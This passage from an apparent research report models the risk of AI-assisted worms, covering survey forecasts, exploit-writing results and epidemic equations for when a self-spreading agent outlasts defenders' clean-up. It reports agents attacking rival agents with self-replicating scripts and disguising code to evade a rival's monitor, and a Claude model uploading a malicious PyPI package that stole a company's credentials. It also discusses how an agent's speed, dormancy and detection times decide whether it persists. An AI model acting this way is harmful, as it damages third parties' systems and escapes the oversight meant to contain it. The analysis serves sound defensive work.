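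A prepared list also hides the worm from network telescopes until it searches beyond the list. Someone has to collect the addresses first, but Staniford and colleagues thought a scan spread over several months would attract little attention. Some of the addresses would be out of date by the time the worm was released.

Collecting addresses takes little reasoning, so a script can do it. An agent would probably help an attacker more by writing the exploit.

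### Exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, tried to estimate how much damage such help could cause. They considered worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, and excluded worms that rewrite themselves after release. Their analysis centres on what they call "elite exploits", which need no action by the victim, let an attacker run any code over the network with at least administrator rights, and work on more than 10 million machines.

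Halstead and Righetti argue that an exploit like EternalBlue is by far the hardest part of a worm to develop. EternalBlue reportedly took its developers almost a year. WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within eleven weeks of its leak, and they count no other major worm attack since 2009. Prices support their argument, since brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while a program that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

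Two outbreaks are not much evidence. Both were the work of states, although anyone could have used the leaked exploits, which suggests that the rest of the work was hard too. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this, and their rough estimates of the labour behind WannaCry range from 3 to 25 person-months. NotPetya is also an imperfect example, because it used its exploits only as a last resort. Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm might combine several weaker exploits instead of relying on one elite exploit, in which case AI could raise the risk before it can produce elite exploits.

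### The estimated rise in risk

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. They received 21 responses in July and August 2025 and 17 in December 2025 and January 2026, only four of them from experts. Respondents had to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model, which had no safeguards.

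| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because data-damaging worms have caused only about $1 billion in damage a year on average since 2009. They put more weight on their other estimates, including a simple model of the first major attack in a year:

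expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D.

D is the damage from one attack. The five values of p belong to five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each is the chance that someone in that class is able and willing to release such a worm that year. The expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one attack. AI help raises the values of p and increases expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90 percent ranges are wide, covering one to two orders of magnitude.

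The model leaves out any benefit to defenders, who could use the same AI to find and patch flaws. How much this matters depends partly on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some evidence that they might not. Forty-five cooperating agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately with the same model found 21, only 12 of which were among the 266. A defender relying on the smaller search would have missed the other 254. However, the larger search used about four times as much text from the model, and about half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to examine, so a defender who searched as widely might do much better.

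### Worse versions of WannaCry and NotPetya

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry could have done more damage without its kill switch, and NotPetya could have done more if it had also spread between organizations. If Microsoft had not already released a patch, as many as 400 million computers could have been vulnerable to WannaCry.

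Halstead and Righetti's simplest calculation starts from 230,000 infected computers after seven hours and assumes the number keeps doubling every 1.2 hours. Four hours after that point, the worm would have infected 2 million computers and caused $21 billion in damage. The totals would have reached 24 million computers and $210 billion after eight hours, and 444 million computers and $3.9 trillion after 13. Halstead and Righetti reject the highest figures because growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of targets and people disconnected their machines. Damage also does not rise in proportion to infections, since a company that has already shut down loses little more when further computers fail.

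The input figures are also uncertain. If WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours, it could have reached 230,000 computers in seven hours only by starting on about 4,000, so it either had a large head start or spread faster at first. Kryptos Logic's estimate of one to two million affected systems would make the cost per computer four to nine times lower than a count of 230,000 does.

Other methods gave widely different estimates. Replacing 5 percent of the world's computers, the share that a Ukrainian official said NotPetya had destroyed in Ukraine, would have cost $25 billion. Ukraine's finance minister estimated the damage at 0.5 percent of the country's economic output, and the same share of world output would be $408 billion. The insurance market Lloyd's had published three scenarios for a similar worm, with losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settled on roughly $100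 billion for a worst-case attack in 2017, and they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today. They think damage on the 2017 scale would now be harder to cause, because newer versions of Windows and modern monitoring software would stop many simple worms.

### What newer models can do

In the survey's first wave, the median expert expected AI to provide this level of help in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts look conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. It produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the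 patch's release.

One of its exploits nearly met the definition of an elite exploit. It took full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system over the network, without any user action, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines to meet the 10 million threshold. These results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, so they do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do with the model.

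Access is another limit. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organizations, and later released a related model, Fable, to the public with strong safeguards. In mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti still treated an open-weight model at this level as hypothetical, though they could not rule out that one would provide the help described in their survey. The open-weight GLM-5.2 succeeded in Anthropic's eight-device test, but that test measured copying between devices that required no login. This does not show that open-weight models have caught up, because finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software is much harder.

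### Code that agents have released

Agents have already written hostile programs and left them to run. In one of the tests Anthropic described in August 2026, three agents running the same Claude model shared a server, and each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. The agents assumed their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and attacked them with what Anthropic calls "self-replicating malware". Anthropic's examples include scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and malicious code disguised as another agent's. None of the published examples spread from machine to machine, so they are not worms in the usual sense.

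The agents divided the work between scripts, which ran continuously, and the model, which studied rivals' code and changed its own. An agent running Opus 4.8 decided to give its script a new random name for each release, because rivals might stop programs by name. Another, running Opus 4.6, planned to make its program report itself as a rival's version so that the rival's automatic monitor would leave it alone. The monitor was fixed code, so an agent that had worked out its rule could plan around it.

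A Claude model has also released malicious code on the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It found a document with instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the Python package repository.

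The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. One system belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems.

The package reached a new system only when a person or program downloaded it. It was not a worm, because it did not copy itself into other packages as Shai-Hulud did. But the incident shows how slow reasoning can produce code that is soon running in many places. The model worked on the exercise for at least ten hours, and the package reached 15 systems in an hour.

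In July Anthropic said the model believed it was in a simulation, but in September it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent that was supposed to test a worm in isolation could make a similar mistake and release it early.

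### What the released worm inherits

David Lie told Scientific American that before AI, worms could only follow their designer's instructions. A fast worm written by an agent has the same limit, and its pool of vulnerable hosts still shrinks as people install patches. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft figures showing that 80 to 90 percent of Windows patches are in place after a month, which is much faster than in Code Red's time. An agent could include several exploits, but the worm would still be unable to infect new hosts once patches had closed all the vulnerabilities it used.

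The worm also keeps any fault that the agent missed. An agent could run the code many times in a simulated network and would probably notice a fault like the repeated address lists that slowed the first version of Code Red. It might miss one like WannaCry's kill switch, which had no effect until someone registered the domain that the worm checked. Different attackers who used the same model might also release worms with the same weaknesses. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a project's code. If the attackers' worms were that similar, a defence against one might work against others.

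The agent could get around these limits by issuing new versions. Conficker's author took weeks to produce each one, but an agent as capable as Mythos Preview might need only hours. It could send updates to infected machines, unless defenders had blocked the channel, or release a new worm with a different exploit. Before it could fix a fault, it would have to learn that copies were failing, either from reports they sent back or from what defenders published.

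This arrangement needs only one machine that can run the model, or one account with a provider, so the worm can infect cameras and old computers as easily as servers. It also brings back a central point for defenders to attack. If they found the agent's server, or the provider closed the agent's account, copies already running would continue to spread, but only with the exploits and faults of their last version.

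## Spread against removal: what makes an infection last

The growth model needs a term for removal to predict whether an infection will last. The resulting model has two versions, because a cleaned machine may be immune or open to reinfection.

### If cleaned machines can catch the worm again

Let i be the infected share of the host pool (a in the earlier equation), b the rate at which one infected machine infects others while almost the whole pool is clean (K earlier), and d the removal rate. Then

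di/dt = b i (1 − i) − d i.

The first term is the old growth equation. The second subtracts the machines that people clean, which go straight back into the pool. While i is small, the infection grows at the rate b − d, so it survives only if b is greater than d. Growth stops when b (1 − i) = d, and the infected share settles at

i = 1 − d/b.

Kephart and White applied this equation to computer viruses in 1991, according to *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues. In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess simulated 100 machines with b five times d. The number of infected machines rose and then levelled off, and the level calculated from the formula is 80. When b was 10 percent below d, the virus infected a few machines and then died out. A virus can also die out early by chance when b is above d. If it starts on one machine, the probability is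 d/b, or one in five at the first simulation's rates.

Once the infection has settled, it would end on its own only if every machine happened to be clear at the same time. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that this might take as long as the age of the universe.

### If cleaned machines stay immune

Let s be the share of machines that are vulnerable and not yet infected. Then

ds/dt = −b s i

di/dt = b s i − d i.

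The infection grows only while s is greater than d/b. Unless new vulnerable machines appear, s can only fall, so the infection eventually shrinks and dies out, however fast it spread.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added two factors to this version: people also patch machines that the worm has not reached, and b falls as the worm's traffic overloads routers. Their model reproduces the drop in Code Red's scanning in the hours before midnight on 19 July 2001, which the simple growth curve cannot. More than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning by then. The model also implies that Code Red had infected only about 60 percent of vulnerable machines by 19:00 UTC, when Staniford and colleagues thought it had infected nearly all of them. The model's close fit to the data is weak evidence for the 60 percent figure,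 because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data.

They considered the first version unsuitable for a single worm, because a patched machine usually stays immune. That fits a patched web server, but the devices Mirai infected went back online with the same password. An AI agent falls between these cases, because fixing one weakness may leave another it can use.

A third rate, w, covers the cases in between. If immune machines become vulnerable again at the rate w, for example because someone publishes a new flaw, the infected share settles at

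i = (1 − d/b) × w / (w + d).

When w is very large, this is the first version. When w is zero, the infection dies out.

### An agent that doubles every three days

Suppose an agent would double its numbers every three days if nobody removed it. Its b is then ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 a day. An infected machine stays infected for 1/d days on average, so the agent dies out if 1/d is less than 1/b, which is about 4.3 days. The table assumes that cleaned machines can be reinfected.

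| Average time infected | Early change in numbers | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Halves every 6.8 days | 0 |
| 4 days | Halves every 37 days | 0 |
| 5 days | Doubles every 22 days | 13% |
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | 57% |
| 30 days | Doubles every 3.5 days | 86% |

Near the threshold, a one-day difference in how soon machines are cleaned decides whether the agent survives. An infection just below the threshold can still take a long time to disappear. If machines are cleaned after four days on average, the number infected would take about a year to fall from 1,000 to one. Conficker's decline of about 0.9 percent a week looks like a similar near balance between infection and removal.

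The threshold can also be stated as a median, which is how detection times are usually published. If an infected machine has the same chance of being cleaned every day, the agent dies out when defenders clean half of any group of newly infected machines within one doubling time, which is three days here.

### Slower detection, new flaws and faster models

The next table starts from the agent above with an average of ten days until cleaning and changes one thing at a time. The last two rows show an agent that works at half the speed.

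| Case | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 57% |
| Defenders take 20 days instead of 10 | 78% |
| Cleaned machines are immune for 60 days on average | 8% |
| Cleaned machines are immune for a year on average | 1.5% |
| Faster inference: doubles every day | 86% |
| Slower agent: doubles every six days | 13% |
| Slower agent, and defenders take 20 days | 57% |

Slower detection gives each copy of the agent more time to infect other hosts, and the infection settles at a higher level.

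New flaws matter most when cleaning makes machines immune, because they can then keep the agent on a small share of machines when it would otherwise disappear. However, making cleaned machines vulnerable again does not change the threshold. If defenders clean machines in three days on average, this agent dies out even if every cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again. New flaws can prevent this only if they raise b, for example by making more machines vulnerable than before or by making each attack quicker.

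Faster inference raises b. An agent that doubles every day survives unless defenders clean the average machine within 1.4 days. But faster inference speeds up only part of the work. If inference takes up half of the three-day doubling time, and copying files and waiting for targets take up the rest, even instant inference would only cut the doubling time to a day and a half.

The slower agent's share falls from 57 to 13 percent, and it returns to 57 percent only if defenders also take twice as long to clean its machines. Because the share depends on the ratio d/b, an agent that slows down increases its share only if its removal rate falls by a larger proportion than its infection rate. Working at half speed to avoid detection would reduce its share if it kept each machine infected only 50 percent longer.

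A slow worm can last longer than a fast one if cleaned machines stay immune, because it takes longer to use up its pool of vulnerable machines. In a pool of 10,000 machines that take ten days to clean on average, a worm with a b of 0.69 a day would peak at about 5,800 infected machines and disappear in three or four months. With a b of 0.12, it would peak at about 150 machines and could last nearly two years. But this assumes that nobody patches an uninfected machine in all that time. The slow worm starts to decline once owners have patched 17 percent of the pool, while the fast one could keep growing until 86 percent of the pool was infected or patched.

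### How long intruders stay

Mandiant, part of Google, investigates break-ins for its customers. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its detection in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For an agent that doubles every three days, that median would mean an infected share of 79 percent. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days. Some intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software.

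These times are an uncertain guide to d. They end at detection, and cleaning the machines takes more time. They also cover whole break-ins rather than single machines, and a company that finds one infected machine may quickly find the others. Most of the intruders were people, many of them trying to hide, so an agent as noisy as the Toronto one might last much less than 14 days. The espionage cases show that slow, careful intruders can stay hidden for months, but an agent may lack their skill.

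The average also depends heavily on neglected machines. Suppose that owners clean nine tenths of infected machines after three days on average, but the remaining tenth stay infected for 100 days. The overall average is then 12.7 days, about three times the threshold, so the agent survives even though most owners respond quickly. If those owners took one day instead of three, the average would still be 10.9 days.

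### How long patches take

A patch usually lowers b but does not remove a worm already running on a machine. Recent figures on patching mostly cover flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), published by Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the report, says that 35 percent of affected installations were still unpatched 28 days after a flaw joined CISA's list, compared with 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of a patch soon. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days.

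Part of the difference comes from what each company counts. Qualys also gives a median of nine days, measured from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it there. Fixing the flaw across an organization takes longer because the work isn't complete until the slowest machine is patched. According to Abbasi, people closed more flaws than ever and did not become slower at patching, but the number of affected installations in the data rose by 78 percent in a year.

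For a worm with one exploit, b falls in proportion to the unpatched share. With 35 percent of machines unpatched, a worm that had doubled every three days would need to keep each machine for an average of 12 days, instead of 4.3, to avoid dying out. With 9 percent unpatched, it would need 48 days. Mandiant's median of 14 days corresponds to an average of about 20 if the chance of detection is the same every day. At that removal rate, the worm would still be growing after four weeks of patching but would die out once only 9 percent of machines were unpatched.

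Patching slows an agent less if the agent has several ways to break in. About half of the Toronto agent's successes used weaknesses that no vendor's patch would correct. If patching only halved b, the agent would need to survive just eight or nine days on each machine, and it would survive 20 on average. This comparison favours the agent, because the researchers planted those weaknesses, and owners can change a weak password or a bad setting without a patch.

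US policy now treats patching and removal as separate tasks. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that ranks flaws by whether attackers are using them, whether an attack can be automated, whether the machine faces the internet and how much control an attacker would gain. Federal agencies have three days to fix flaws with the most dangerous combination of these factors. In some cases they must also check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch. Unlike the patch alone, this check can raise d. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for adopting matching rules.

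### How soon attackers use new flaws

New flaws add to the pool of vulnerable hosts only if attackers can use them before owners install the patch, and they often can. Kutscher puts the average time to exploitation at about minus seven days, which means that attacks began, on average, about a week before the patch came out. The figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) comes from the security company Rapid7 and covers the third quarter of 2026.

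The security company VulnCheck's figures appear to show slower exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A few flaws that attackers used long before publication can pull an average below zero with little effect on a median, and flaws may join VulnCheck's list some time after the first attack. Although the median time fell, VulnCheck (2026) also found that attackers had used a smaller share of the listed flaws on or before the day of publication, 23 percent compared with 29 percent in 2025.

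AI lets people with few resources launch very fast attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one operator directed a few hundred agents at a print-management program. The agents, running a cheap open-weight model, wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and first broke into a real victim less than four hours after starting. When the main attack began the next morning, it compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and the total reached 395. The paper does not describe the attack copying itself from victim to victim, but a worm could use exploits prepared in the same way.

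Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may also become harder. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw concerned and found it well before the public patch.

### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same models to reduce the number of vulnerable hosts before an attack. Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave vetted organizations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Fixing them was slower, and by 22 May open-source developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

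Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records for VulnCheck about five months into the project. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then, and less than a tenth had reached the developers. Its detailed record marked 202 as fixed, while its summary page gave 421, which is still less than 2 percent of the findings. Many of the rest may matter little, because Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as serious or critical, but the developers agreed on only about half.

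Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model. AI can therefore greatly speed up patch writing when the same people control the code and decide whether to change it, but users still have to install the patches.

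In the model, a flaw that developers fix and users patch before attackers learn of it never adds vulnerable hosts to the pool. A flaw that becomes public before then adds to the pool until users have patched it. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that advanced models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Only about 1 percent of AI-discovered flaws are known to have been exploited, which fits this view, although many are new and attackers may exploit more of them later.

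Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders a powerful model four months before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it everywhere takes 43 days, about two months in total. Four months might therefore be enough to fix a typical flaw in a well-run organization, but not in installations that have no prospect of a patch.

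### What the model leaves out

The equations treat every machine as equally likely to infect every other. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that uneven connections lower the threshold. In their model, an infection dies out if the infection rate per link, divided by the removal rate, is less than 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections (a measure of how strongly those connections reinforce each other). Suppose one server is linked to 100 office computers that aren't linked to each other. The average machine has about two links, so the simple model puts the threshold at about 0.5. But λ is the square root of 100, or 10, so their model puts it at 0.1. A worm could therefore persist at a fifth of the infection rate that the simple model requires, because it keeps returning through the server. Defenders can use this unevenness by protecting the server first.

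The removal term represents people cleaning each machine independently. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, proposed a "kill signal", in which finding one infected machine leads people to check its neighbours. They thought it could explain why well-protected businesses had so few infections. A kill signal would work especially well against an agent whose copies stay in contact, since each copy could lead investigators to others.

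A single large clean-up has less lasting effect. In early March 1992, news reports about the Michelangelo virus led huge numbers of people to check their computers. According to White and colleagues, these people found Stoned, a more common virus, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports of viruses fell for a few months and then rose again. The model predicts this return, because a one-time clean-up lowers i but does not change b or d.

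Defenders also learn, so d can rise during an outbreak. If nobody noticed the three-day agent for two weeks, it would grow from one copy to about 25. If defenders then recognized its traces and cut the average time to cleaning to three days, those copies would disappear in about a month. The agent might change its behaviour in response, but the model cannot represent the two sides adapting to each other. Defenders have a good start against current AI-assisted malware, because less than 2.5 percent of the cases in Verizon's data used techniques that had at most one known earlier example.

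Finally, the model assumes that every copy keeps attacking and has the same chance of discovery each day. A dormant copy infects nothing, but it also produces little for defenders to find. Dormancy would lower both b and d, so it would not necessarily help on average. A few dormant copies could still survive a clean-up, as one copy did in Toronto when the researchers missed it. If a surviving copy started spreading again after defenders had stopped looking, and the same weaknesses were still open, doubling every three days would turn it into about 1,000 copies in a month.
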